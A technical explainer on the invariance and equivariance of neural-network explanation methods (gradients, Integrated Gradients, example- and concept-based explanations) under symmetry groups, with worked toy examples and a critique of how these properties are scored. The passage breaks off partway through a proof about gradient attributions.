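# Explanation invariance and equivariance under symmetry groups

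## Symmetries, invariant networks and types of explanation

An explanation method takes a trained neural network and one of its inputs and explains the output, for instance by identifying which parts of the input or which training examples mattered. Engineers design many networks so that certain changes to the input, such as shifting, rotating or reordering it, do not change the output. An explanation is invariant if it stays the same under those changes, and equivariant if it changes along with the input.

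*Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) trains a small network to tell normal heartbeats from abnormal ones in electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity that each cover one beat in 187 time steps. If a recording is shifted by twenty steps, with whatever runs off the end re-entering at the start, it still shows the same heartbeat, and the network returns the same diagnosis. If a heat map highlighted an irregular spike in the original recording, one expects the highlight to move twenty steps with the spike (equivariance). If the explanation is instead a list of the training recordings that most influenced the diagnosis, one expects the list to stay the same (invariance).

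### Groups, representations and orbits

A symmetry group is a set of reversible transformations of the input that is closed under composition, meaning that applying one transformation after another always gives a transformation in the set. For a signal with three entries, the cyclic shifts by zero, one and two places form a group. Shifting by one place and then by two returns every entry to its original position, so each of these shifts undoes the other. The heartbeat recordings have 187 cyclic shifts. Groups of reorderings are much larger, since $n$ items have $n!$ orderings, or 3,628,800 for ten items.

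The task determines which transformations belong in the group. Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues (2021) use reflection as an example in *Geometric Deep Learning*. A tissue slide can go under the microscope with either side up, so its mirror image is equivalent to it, but mirroring a road sign can change its meaning.

To apply a symmetry to data one needs numbers. A group representation is the rule that assigns to each symmetry $g$ a matrix $\rho[g]$ acting on inputs, in such a way that composing two symmetries corresponds to multiplying their matrices. (Machine-learning papers also use "representation" for what a network computes internally; here those quantities are "internal activations".) For the shift by one place on three entries,

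$$\rho[g]=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \rho[g]\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is a permutation representation, meaning that its matrices only reorder the entries of the input. An orthogonal representation is one whose matrices preserve lengths and angles, or equivalently, whose matrices have inverses equal to their transposes. Every permutation representation is orthogonal, but some orthogonal representations do more than reorder entries. For example, rotating a point in the plane by 45° takes (1, 0) to roughly (0.71, 0.71), which has the same length but is not a reordering of the original coordinates. Converting metres to centimetres is also reversible, but it multiplies lengths by a hundred, so it is neither orthogonal nor a permutation.

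The orbit of an input is the set of inputs that the symmetries map it to. Under cyclic shifts, the orbit of (1, 2, 0) consists of (1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 2) and (2, 0, 1), while the constant signal (5, 5, 5) is the only member of its orbit. The nodes and edges of a graph also have orbits.

A function $f$ is invariant under the group if

$$f(\rho[g]x)=f(x)\quad\text{for every symmetry } g \text{ and every input } x,$$

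and equivariant if

$$f(\rho[g]x)=\rho'[g]\,f(x),$$

where $\rho'$ is the representation that acts on outputs. A network that reports the probability of a cat in a picture should be invariant when the cat moves one pixel to the right. A network that outlines the cat should be equivariant, because the outline has to move one pixel as well. The output may have a different shape from the input (a colour image has three channels, an outline mask one per class), which is why $\rho'$ need not equal $\rho$. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which $\rho'[g]$ does nothing, as *Symmetry-driven graph neural networks* (2021) notes. Readers who come from signal processing should beware that their textbooks routinely write "shift-invariant" for what is here shift-equivariant.

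### Where the invariance comes from

Making every layer invariant is the most direct way to get an invariant network, but it works badly because an invariant linear function depends on its input only through the input's average over the group. Such a function takes the same value at every point of an orbit, so it equals its own average over the group, and linearity lets one move that average inside the function. Bronstein and colleagues point out that for images under translation, only the average colour remains.

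Invariant networks therefore usually start with equivariant layers, with nonlinear functions between them that act on each entry individually and preserve the equivariance. An invariant operation, such as a sum or average over all positions (global pooling), comes near the end. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) restates this design as common to convolutional networks, graph networks and networks on sets.

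For signals and images the equivariant layer is a convolution. With a filter three entries wide it computes

$$y_u=\theta_{-1}x_{u-1}+\theta_0x_u+\theta_1x_{u+1},$$

with the same weights $\theta$ at every position $u$ and with positions counted cyclically, so that the last entry is the left-hand neighbour of the first. Take the filter that subtracts from each entry its left-hand neighbour. It turns (1, 2, 0) into (1, 1, −2), and the shifted signal (0, 1, 2) into (−2, 1, 1), the same output shifted. Replace negative numbers by zero and add everything up, and both signals give 2. The shared weights are not merely one option among several, because a matrix commutes with the cyclic shift exactly when it is a circular convolution.

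In the heartbeat network the invariance is exact. Its three convolutional layers wrap around the ends of the recording (circular padding) and move along it one step at a time (stride 1), and then the network averages over all positions. Off-the-shelf convolutional networks usually lack at least one of these properties. Many discard every second position after a layer to save computation, which alone breaks the symmetry. For example, the first and third entries of (1, 0, 1, 0) sum to 2, but after a shift by one place both entries are 0. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, identified such layers as the cause of the drastic changes that small image shifts can cause in the output of modern networks, and reduced these changes by filtering out fine detail before the discarding step. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*,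 replaced the discarding step with an adaptive sampling scheme and report 100% consistent classification under shifts, even in untrained networks. Invariance to whole-pixel circular shifts does not guarantee invariance to the fractional shifts that occur when a camera moves. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, argue that invariance to fractional shifts requires changes to the nonlinear layers as well.

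Flattening is another common way that networks lose exact invariance. The network lists the activations of all positions side by side and gives each its own weight instead of averaging over positions, so the output depends on location again. Crabbé and van der Schaar deliberately build such variants of the heartbeat network. One of them, trained on randomly shifted recordings, becomes almost invariant. A network whose output changes slightly under the symmetries is called approximately invariant.

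Graphs call for a different group, because their nodes come in no particular order. Suppose the rows of a matrix $X$ hold the features of the nodes and a matrix $A$ records which nodes share an edge. Renumbering the nodes by a permutation matrix $P$ turns $X$ into $PX$ and $A$ into $PAP^{\mathsf T}$, and describes the same graph. In a message-passing network each node $u$ gets new features

$$h_u=\phi\big(x_u,\{\!\{x_v : v \text{ a neighbour of } u\}\!\}\big).$$

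The function $\phi$ is the same at every node and ignores the order of the neighbours, typically because it sums over them. The double braces mark a collection in which order is irrelevant but repeats count. Renumbering the nodes renumbers the new features in the same way, and a final sum over all nodes then makes the output invariant. One of the networks in Crabbé and van der Schaar has this form. It takes a molecule, represented as a graph of atoms, and predicts whether the molecule causes mutations.

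Without the edges, a graph is just a set, and the construction shrinks to

$$f(X)=\phi\Big(\sum_u\psi(x_u)\Big),$$

where $\psi$ processes each element alone and $\phi$ processes the sum. This is the pattern of Deep Sets, an architecture from 2017. It suits clouds of points measured on the surface of an object, where the numbering of the points means nothing. A classifier that only counts the words of a film review fits the pattern too. For graphs and sets alike the invariance is exact by construction, apart from rounding in the arithmetic.

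Rotations of images are harder to handle. Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, gave a general construction for planar rotations and reflections. Kundu and Kondor (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions*, explain that the output of a layer in a steerable network depends on orientation as well as position, and that the network need not learn a separate filter for an edge at every angle. The equivariance is exact on a continuous plane but not generally on a pixel grid. A quarter turn carries pixels onto pixels, but a 45° turn puts most of them between grid points, so the image has to be interpolated. According to *Group Equivariant Stand-Alone Self-Attention For Vision* (2020), interpolating a small filter can distort it severely, and steerable networks avoid this by building their filters from continuous functions that rotate without distortion.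 The image itself is still a grid, however, and *SO(2) and O(2) Equivariance in Image Recognition with Bessel-Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that exact equivariance to all rotations is rarely possible numerically. Kundu and Kondor describe the resulting errors in practice as small but notable.

Crabbé and van der Schaar use steerable image classifiers whose design pushes them strongly towards invariance under reflections and rotations by multiples of 45°, but training can undo this invariance. These classifiers too are therefore only approximately invariant, even though the tests use only quarter turns and reflections.

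### Three types of explanation

Feature attribution gives each input feature (a time step, a pixel, a node feature) a score for its contribution to the output. The result has the same shape as the input, and for images people usually display it as a heat map, or saliency map. Below, $f(x)$ is a single number, such as the probability of one class.

The simplest attribution is the gradient,

$$e_i(x)=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x),$$

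the rate at which the output changes as feature $i$ changes slightly. A small network makes the arithmetic easy to follow:

$$f(x)=x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_3x_1.$$

The function $f(x)=x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_3x_1$ multiplies each entry by its right-hand neighbour, counting cyclically, and adds up the products. This is an equivariant step followed by pooling, so $f$ is invariant under cyclic shifts. With only three entries, it is also invariant under every other reordering. Its gradient is $(x_2+x_3,\;x_1+x_3,\;x_1+x_2)$. The output is 2 at both $x=(1,2,0)$ and the shifted input $(0,1,2)$, while the gradient changes from $(2,1,3)$ to $(3,2,1)$, which is the same map shifted by one place.

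The third feature of (1, 2, 0) gets the highest score although its value is zero. The score is correct, since a small increase in that feature would raise the output fastest, but it is not what most people mean by a contribution. A feature that does contribute can also get a score of zero. If a network's output rises with $x$ up to $x=1$ and is flat from there on, its gradient at $x=2$ is zero, even though the output would be lower without the feature.

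"Without the feature" only makes sense relative to something. A baseline $\bar x$ is the reference input against which an attribution method compares the input it explains. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suggest a black image for image networks and the all-zero embedding vector for text; for the heartbeats Crabbé and van der Schaar use a signal that is zero throughout. The method of Sundararajan and colleagues, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the gradient on the way:

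$$e_i(x)=(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar x+t(x-\bar x)\big)\,dt.$$

The scores add up to $f(x)-f(\bar x)$, a property called completeness. For the toy network with the baseline (0, 0, 0), the gradient at a fraction $t$ of the way to the input is $t$ times the gradient at the input, so the integral is half the gradient at the input. Integrated Gradients therefore gives (1, 1, 0) at the input (1, 2, 0), which sums to 2 as completeness requires, and (0, 1, 1) at (0, 1, 2).

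One of the axioms used to derive Integrated Gradients, symmetry-preservation, is narrower than equivariance. It requires two features to get equal scores if swapping them never changes the network's output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. This constrains each explanation separately, whereas equivariance relates the explanations of different inputs. The axioms also do not single out Integrated Gradients on their own. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, cautions that each derivation fixes the class of attributions and the path in advance.

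Ablation dispenses with gradients. It replaces one feature by its baseline value and records how far the output falls:

$$e_i(x)=f(x)-f\big(r_i(x)\big),$$

where $r_i(x)$ is the input $x$ with $\bar x_i$ in place of $x_i$. At (1, 2, 0) with the zero baseline, removing either the first or the second entry destroys the only nonzero product, and removing the third does nothing. The scores are (2, 2, 0), and at the shifted input (0, 2, 2). They sum to 4, twice the output, because both factors get full credit for a product that Integrated Gradients divides between them. The methods disagree about how much each feature matters, then, but on this network all of them shift their scores when the input shifts.

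An example-based explanation scores each training example by its relevance to a prediction, so it is a vector with one entry per training example. Influence functions, for instance, use the gradient of the training loss to estimate how much each training example affected the network's error on a given input. Other methods compare internal activations. SimplEx, for example, approximates the input's activations as a weighted mixture of the training examples' activations, and the weights are the explanation.

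Concept-based explanations identify which human-named concepts a network's internal activations contain. For the heartbeats, the concepts are four categories of abnormal beat that cardiologists use, including premature ventricular and fusion beats. Researchers collect recordings with and without a concept, feed them to the network, and fit a classifier that tells the two groups apart by their activations. A linear classifier gives a concept activation vector, and a more flexible, kernel-based one gives a concept activation region. Researchers often use these classifiers to study how a network relates a concept to a whole class, but the classifier itself predicts whether the concept is present in each input. Applying a symmetry to the input may change that prediction.

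### The requirement

For an invariant network, feature attributions should be equivariant, with the same representation acting on the scores as on the input, $e(\rho[g]x)=\rho[g]e(x)$, while example-based and concept-based explanations should be invariant, $e(\rho[g]x)=e(x)$. Crabbé and van der Schaar introduced this requirement in its general form, for any finite symmetry group and all three types of explanation, and proposed scores for how far a method departs from it. Yipei Wang and Xiaoqian Wang had introduced a similar consistency score in 2021, for attributions and affine transformations such as shifts and rotations. Whether a concept-based explanation should be invariant depends on the concept. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines both concept invariance, with the example that "a rotated zero remains a zero", and concept equivariance, for concepts that preserve information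 about the transformation. For example, "contains a wheel" should still apply after a quarter turn of the picture, but "wheel on the left" should change with the picture.

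## How explanation invariance and equivariance are measured

Some explanation methods are exactly invariant or equivariant, while others are far from it. To measure how close a method comes, Crabbé and van der Schaar apply every symmetry in the group to an input and explain each transformed copy. They then average the similarity between these explanations and the ones that exact invariance or equivariance would produce.

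### The two scores

The invariance score is for explanations that should stay the same. At an input $x$ it is

$$\mathrm{Inv}(e,x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal G}s\big[e(\rho[g]x),\,e(x)\big],$$

where $|\mathcal G|$ is the number of symmetries in the group and $s$ measures the similarity of two explanations. The equivariance score is for explanations that should change with the input:

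$$\mathrm{Equiv}(e,x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal G}s\big[e(\rho[g]x),\,\rho'[g]\,e(x)\big].$$

Here $\rho'$ acts on explanations, and for feature attributions it equals $\rho$. In line with the requirement, the equivariance score applies to feature attributions and the invariance score to example-based and concept-based explanations. Using the wrong score would penalize correct behaviour. For example, the attributions (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) are shifted copies of each other, but comparing them directly gives a similarity of only 0.5.

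If the explanation consists of real numbers, $s$ is the cosine similarity

$$s(a,b)=\frac{a^{\mathsf T}b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A concept-based explanation is a list of yes-or-no answers, one per concept, and for these $s$ is the accuracy, meaning the share of answers that agree. For example, if shifting a heartbeat flips the answer for one of the four kinds of abnormal beat, the similarity for that shift is 0.75.

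### A worked example

For the earlier toy network $f(x)=x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_3x_1$, Integrated Gradients with the baseline (0, 0, 0) gives the attributions (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) for the input (1, 2, 0) and its two shifted copies. The attributions shift by the same number of places as the inputs, so the equivariance score is 1.

The baseline is now (1, 0, 0), which changes when it is shifted. The gradient of this network is linear in the input, so its average along the path is the gradient at the halfway point. The halfway point between (1, 0, 0) and the input (1, 2, 0) is (1, 1, 0), where the gradient is (1, 1, 2). Multiplying this gradient elementwise by the difference between input and baseline, (0, 2, 0), gives the attribution (0, 2, 0). The attributions for the other two inputs are computed the same way.

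| Input | Attribution | Attribution it should have | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 2) | (−1.5, 1.5, 2) | (0, 0, 2) | 0.686 |
| (2, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0, 1.5) | (2, 0, 0) | 0.316 |

The equivariance score is the average of the last column, 0.667. All three attributions add up to 2, as completeness requires, so a completeness check would not have revealed the problem.

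One of the three terms comes from the identity, the symmetry that leaves the input unchanged, and a deterministic method always gets a 1 for it. This raises the score considerably from the 0.501 it would be without the identity. The effect shrinks as groups grow. A deterministic method whose similarities average zero over the other symmetries would still score 0.125 for the eight quarter turns and reflections of a square picture, and 0.005 for the 187 shifts of a heartbeat. Scores for small and large groups are therefore not quite on the same scale. If $S$ is the score of a deterministic method, its score without the identity is $(|\mathcal G|S-1)/(|\mathcal G|-1)$.

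The score also depends on which member of the orbit is used as the starting input. It is 0.797 for (0, 1, 2) and 0.674 for (2, 0, 1), although the network gives all three inputs in the orbit the same output. This matters mainly to someone interested in a single input.

### Sampling from large groups

A cloud of 1,000 points has 1000! orderings, a number with 2,568 digits, so nobody can compute the average over all of them. For such groups Crabbé and van der Schaar draw $N_{\text{samp}}$ symmetries $G_1,G_2,\dots$ uniformly at random and average over these and over the $N_{\text{test}}$ test inputs $x^1,x^2,\dots$:

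$$\widehat{\mathrm{Equiv}}(e)=\frac{\sum_{n,m}s\big[e(\rho[G_m]x^n),\,\rho'[G_m]\,e(x^n)\big]}{N_{\text{samp}}\,N_{\text{test}}},$$

where $n$ runs over the test inputs and $m$ over the sampled symmetries.

They do this with 50 symmetries for the molecules and point clouds, and state that they computed the scores for all other datasets exactly. That cannot be literally true of the film reviews, which have up to 128 words and so up to 128! orderings.

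How accurate is the estimate? Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to fall from its expected value. Each similarity lies between −1 and 1, so the probability of an error of $t$ or more is at most

$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{N_{\text{test}}\,N_{\text{samp}}\,t^2}{2}\right).$$

With 1,000 test inputs and 50 symmetries, the probability of an error of 0.02 or more is at most about 0.00009. Crabbé and van der Schaar use this case to argue that all their scores are precise. The case applies to the point clouds, but they tested only 433 molecules, for which the bound is about 0.026, weaker but still good enough for most purposes. For a single input, the bound at $t=0.02$ is 1.98, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. With 50 symmetries, the inequality guarantees the score of one input only to within about 0.38 at 95% confidence.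 Getting to within 0.02 would take roughly 18,400 symmetries.

The inequality also assumes that the similarities are independent, but the formula's symmetries $G_m$ have no index for the input, so as written every test input gets the same 50. An unusually harmful symmetry then lowers the similarity for all the inputs together. For a fixed test set, this leaves only 50 independent draws, and the guarantee weakens to $2\exp(-N_{\text{samp}}t^2/2)$, the useless bound for a single input.

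The true error is probably much smaller than that. Almost any random reordering of 1,000 points moves nearly all of them, so the average over the test set should hardly depend on which reorderings one draws. The formula cannot apply literally to molecules, because molecules with different numbers of atoms cannot share a permutation. Drawing new symmetries for each input would make the bound valid and require no additional explanations.

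Crabbé and van der Schaar also plot their estimates against the number of sampled symmetries and find that the estimates settle by 50. They leave out the methods that score close to 1, arguing that these estimates must have converged because such a score requires every sampled similarity to be close to 1. A sample can still miss rare failures. If 50 random symmetries all leave the explanation of an input intact, as much as 6% of the group could still break it, at 95% confidence.

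Some symmetries are so rare that uniform sampling will almost never find them. An automorphism of a graph is a reordering of its nodes that leaves the edges and node features unchanged. A molecule with 30 atoms has about 2.7 × 10³² reorderings, and usually only a tiny fraction of them are automorphisms. Xu, Tao and Tan (2026), in *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, compute the automorphisms exactly with a dedicated program instead of sampling. Because an automorphism maps the graph to itself, the requirement becomes $e(x)=\rho[g]e(x)$, which one can check on a single explanation. They measured an asymmetry of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for gradient-based methods, which is rounding error, and 0.14 to 0.17 for GNNExplainer, which searches for important edges by optimizing a weight for each edge.

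### Scale, chance agreement and worst cases

Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of the two vectors, so a score of 1 shows equivariance only up to a positive scaling factor. For example, a method that returned (1, 1, 0) for one input and (0, 10, 10) for the input shifted by one place would score 1, even though it violates the equation $e(\rho[g]x)=\rho[g]e(x)$.

Crabbé and van der Schaar chose this measure because, they argue, the scale of the scores does not matter in practice. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number changes neither their order nor their ratios. This argument is reasonable for heat maps, which people usually rescale before viewing, but less convincing for methods with completeness, whose scores are in units of the network's output. In the example, (0, 10, 10) adds up to 20, while the output differs from its baseline value by only 2. The length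 of the difference $e(\rho[g]x)-\rho[g]e(x)$ would reflect this error. Cosine similarity is also undefined if either explanation is all zeros, as the gradient is wherever the output is flat.

The score that two unrelated explanations get by chance depends on the type of explanation, so a score of 0.8 can be respectable for one method and no better than chance for another. Two unrelated attributions with many positive and negative entries have a cosine similarity near 0, but if their entries are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the similarity is about 0.75. Accuracy has the same problem with rare concepts. Two classifiers that each detect a concept in 10% of recordings, independently of each other, agree on 82% of them.

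One solution is to report the score alongside the value expected by chance. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) does this for a related problem, which is that repeated runs of SHAP can disagree. SHAP is a widely used attribution method that estimates a feature's average effect across many combinations of the other features. The paper compares the disagreement with the range that randomized models of the explanations would produce, and reports that the choice of similarity measure affects whether the disagreement is visible.

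Averages can also hide failures. If an attribution followed the spike in a heartbeat perfectly for 177 of the 187 shifts, but was unrelated to it (similarity 0) for the ten shifts that split the spike between the two ends of the recording, the score would still be 0.947. In the toy example, the average was 0.667 and the worst case was 0.316. Crabbé and van der Schaar plot how their scores vary between test inputs, but each plotted value is already an average over the group. It would be useful to report the lowest similarity or a low percentile as well. For large groups, though, random sampling finds the worst symmetry only by luck, so a deliberate search would be needed.

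### Randomness and asymmetry

Many explanation methods use randomness. LIME, for instance, fits a simple model to the network's outputs on random variations of the input, and Gradient Shap uses random baselines. Running such a method twice on the same input gives different explanations, which lowers its score even if it treats the symmetries correctly.

In the toy network, a low equivariance score can come from randomness or from asymmetry. Suppose that Integrated Gradients chooses its baseline at random for each run, with (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) equally likely. At (1, 2, 0) the attribution is then (0, 2, 0), (1.5, 0.5, 0) or (1.5, 2, −1.5). If the input shifts, the three possible attributions shift with it and remain equally likely, so the method treats all positions alike. Its expected equivariance score is only 0.713, but the expected similarity between two runs on the same,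 unshifted input is also 0.713, so randomness explains the entire shortfall. With the baseline fixed at (1, 0, 0), repeated runs agree perfectly, so the score of 0.667 is due entirely to asymmetry. Averaging many runs would bring the score with random baselines close to 1 but would not improve the score with the fixed baseline.

For a random method one therefore needs repeated runs on the same input as a control. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), which deals with attributions of a network's uncertainty, defines a suitable quantity and calls it repeatability:

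$$\mathrm{repeatability}(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}s\big[e(x),\,e^{m}(x)\big],$$

where $e^m(x)$ is the explanation from the $m$-th additional run, with a different random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices). The paper uses both cosine similarity and Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores. An equivariance score well below the repeatability is evidence of asymmetry, while a score about equal to it is what noise alone would produce.

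Crabbé and van der Schaar do not report such a control. They attribute the low scores of Gradient Shap and Feature Permutation, which shuffles feature values, to random baselines that are not invariant. But as the toy example shows, baselines can be drawn from an invariant distribution even if each one is not invariant. It is therefore unclear how much the low scores are due to asymmetry and how much to noise that more samples would remove.

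Fixing the seed makes all runs identical, so repeatability is 1, but the asymmetry remains because the "random" baseline is now one arbitrary signal that stays fixed while the input moves, like (1, 0, 0) in the toy example. Xu and colleagues describe a similar problem in explanations that list only the highest-scoring edges of a graph. When several edges tie and the list can't fit them all, software commonly picks whichever comes first in its internal list. In their test, this arbitrary rule scored a perfect 1.0000 for agreement between runs, while choosing at random among equivalent edges scored 0.8005.

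The same confusion affects scores unrelated to symmetry groups. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes ERI-S, which measures how much an explanation drifts under slight input noise. The paper gives independent random attributions as an example of an unstable method, but these would drift just as much with no noise in the input.

### Transformations that cut off part of the picture

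Wang and Wang (2021), in *Self-Interpretable Model with Transformation Equivariant Interpretation*, use a forerunner of the equivariance score that they call the self-consistency score. It is the cosine similarity between $T(e(x))$ and $e(T(x))$, averaged over random transformations $T$ and images $x$.

Shifting or rotating a picture inside a fixed frame leaves empty areas at the edges, which the software fills with zeros. The transformed heat map $T(e(x))$ is also zero there, but the heat map of the transformed picture, $e(T(x))$, may not be, because the explanation method can assign nonzero scores to the filled pixels. Wang and Wang therefore multiply both maps by a mask $m_T$ that is 0 in the filled areas and 1 elsewhere, and compare $m_T\odot T(e(x))$ with $m_T\odot e(T(x))$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

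The mask removes an artefact of the measurement, but it also removes some information. If a network reacts to black corners, an accurate explanation should highlight them, but the score will not measure whether it does. The mask also cannot restore what left the frame. If a rotation cuts off the bow of a ship, the image contains less evidence for "ship", and the explanation may rightly change. Rotation by an arbitrary angle also adds interpolation errors. Even an ideal explanation method could therefore get a self-consistency score below 1.

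Crabbé and van der Schaar mostly avoid these difficulties by choosing transformations that lose nothing. Heartbeats wrap around. Pictures of clothing get a black border ten pixels wide and then move by less than that, so only black pixels wrap around. (Strictly speaking, shifts of zero to nine pixels do not form a group, since two shifts of nine make one of eighteen. They are a subset of the cyclic shifts of the enlarged picture, so the score averages over part of that group.)

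The self-consistency scores also depend heavily on the network. An attribution method that Wang and Wang call linear approximation scored 0.85 on the network they designed and 0.42 on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, although they trained both on randomly transformed pictures. One therefore cannot assume that a method's score on one network will carry over to another.

Wang and Wang supplement the score with a masking test. Using the explanation of the original picture, they black out the $k$ least important pixels, then transform the picture and check whether the network still classifies it correctly. If accuracy declines slowly as $k$ grows, they take this as a sign of good equivariance. The test measures whether pixels that were unimportant before the transformation are still unimportant afterwards. It cannot detect whether the explanation of the transformed picture is in the right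 place, because it never uses that explanation. The frame also affects this test, because the least important pixels tend to be in the corners and the transformation often pushes them out of view. For small $k$, hardly any of the mask is then left.

### Input shifts and small perturbations

Researchers had already tested explanations under changes to the input without using symmetry groups. Crabbé and van der Schaar trace this work back to Kindermans and colleagues, who found that adding a constant to the input values can change feature attributions even though the constant contributes nothing to the prediction.

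We can build a case of this kind from the toy network. Suppose we add 1 to every entry of the input, and a second network subtracts 1 from every entry before doing the same calculation as the first. The second network's output for (2, 3, 1) is 2, the same as the first network's output for (1, 2, 0). But with the all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (1, 1, 0) for the first network and (0, −1.5, 0.5) for the second. The results differ because the first network outputs 0 for the all-zero signal, while the second outputs 3.

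Cyclic shifts leave both networks' outputs and the all-zero baseline unchanged, so Integrated Gradients has an equivariance score of exactly 1 on both networks. A method can be perfectly equivariant and still fail an input-shift test, because the equivariance score compares explanations of the same network at different inputs, while this version of the input-shift test compares explanations of two networks that do equivalent calculations.

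A second line of work looks at small perturbations. The sensitivity measure of Yeh and colleagues (2019) is the largest change in the explanation that a small change in the input can cause:

$$\mathrm{Sens}(e,x)=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\lVert e(x)-e(x')\rVert_2,$$

where the condition means that no feature changes by more than $\epsilon$, set to 0.02 by default in Captum, a common software package for attribution. Sensitivity differs from the equivariance score in almost every respect. It considers small changes in any direction, whereas a symmetry can move a spike halfway across the recording. It takes the worst case instead of the average. It also depends on scale, so multiplying all attributions by ten makes the method ten times as sensitive.

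The reasoning behind sensitivity is that a tiny change in the input should hardly affect the prediction, and so should hardly affect the explanation. Crabbé and van der Schaar call this debatable because some tiny changes, known as adversarial perturbations, alter the prediction drastically. In those cases, the explanation arguably should change too. This objection does not apply to the symmetries of an exactly invariant network, because they leave the prediction unchanged by construction.

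To find out whether the two measures are redundant, they computed both for 1,000 heartbeats. They used the approximately invariant network that they had trained on shifted recordings. (On an exactly invariant network, several methods would score 1 on every input, leaving no variation to correlate with anything.)

| Attribution method | Correlation between sensitivity and equivariance score |
|---|---|
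| Integrated Gradients | −0.62 |
| Gradient Shap | −0.48 |
| Feature Permutation | −0.38 |
| Feature Occlusion | −0.31 |
| Feature Ablation | −0.23 |

The correlations are negative, so more sensitive explanations tend to be less equivariant. But even for Integrated Gradients, a linear relationship with sensitivity accounts for only 38% of the variance in the equivariance score, and for Feature Ablation only 5%. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the measures complement each other. The data support this, although they come from a single network and dataset. For the random methods, some of the correlation may be due to noise, which worsens both scores.

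Many later measures are still based on perturbation. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) credits Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) with one of the first formal stability measures for attributions. It amounts to a local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input among nearby inputs. A later version averages the change over nearby inputs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reviews relative versions, which divide the relative change in the explanation by the change in the input, the network's internal activations or its raw outputs.

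These measures cannot be reused for symmetries without modification. When a heartbeat shifts by twenty steps, a correct attribution shifts too, and a stability measure would count that as instability. The version that divides by the change in the output would divide by zero, because the output of an invariant network does not change. To compare the two attributions correctly, one would first have to move the shifted one back by twenty steps, which more or less gives the equivariance score.

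### Measures from 2026

Recent work on attributions under geometric transformations also measures overlap. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare the regions that attributions highlight in an image and in its mirror image. Their stability measure is a modified intersection over union (the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover), with a penalty for very large regions.

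The penalty is necessary because a region that covers the whole picture always overlaps perfectly with its mirror image. Even moderately large regions overlap substantially by chance. For one standard image network, the highlighted regions covered 55% of the picture on average, and two unrelated regions of that size would have an intersection over union of about 0.38. Intersection over union is also not comparable with cosine similarity. Two equally large regions that share half their area have an intersection over union of 0.33, but their maps of zeros and ones have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Jiao and colleagues compare only the flipped picture with the original, so the identity transformation does not inflate their results.

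All measures that need many explanations per input can require a lot of computation. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) calculates that testing a path-based method such as Integrated Gradients on 100 images, with 50 perturbations each and 200 steps along each path, takes a million forward and backward passes. At 200 steps per path, an exact equivariance score for 1,000 heartbeats and all 187 shifts would take 37 million. The paper proposes estimating the noise in a single attribution map as a substitute for stability that needs less computation. This would not work for equivariance, because a smooth heat map can still be in the wrong place.

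*SEIS* (2026) defines equivariance and invariance scores for the layers of a network, not for explanations. A layer counts as equivariant if some matrix $M$ approximately turns its activations for the original input into those for the transformed input. Since any matrix that fits is allowed, the score measures whether the layer has preserved the information. The equivariance score for explanations is stricter because $\rho'$ is fixed in advance, so an attribution that changes consistently but does not follow $\rho'$ scores lower.

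## Guarantees for gradient-based and perturbation-based attribution

For several attribution methods, one can prove that the explanations of an invariant network are exactly equivariant, so their equivariance does not need to be measured. The proofs need conditions on the symmetries and the baseline that differ between methods. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove the main results for gradients, Integrated Gradients and ablation. Their proofs deal with one symmetry at a time, so they also hold for infinite groups, such as all rotations of the plane. Below, $\rho$ is short for $\rho[g]$, and $\nabla f(\rho x)$ is the gradient of $f$ at $\rho x$.

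### Plain gradients

An invariant network satisfies $f(\rho x)=f(x)$ for every $x$, so both sides also have the same derivative with respect to $x_i$. On the left, a change in $x_i$ changes entry $j$ of $\rho x$ at the rate $\rho_{ji}$, and the chain rule gives

$$\sum_j\rho_{ji}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(\rho x)=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \rho^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla f(\rho x)=\nabla f(x).$$

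Multiplying both sides by the inverse of $\rho^{\mathsf T}$ gives

$$\nabla f(\rho x)=(\rho^{-1})^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla f(x).$$

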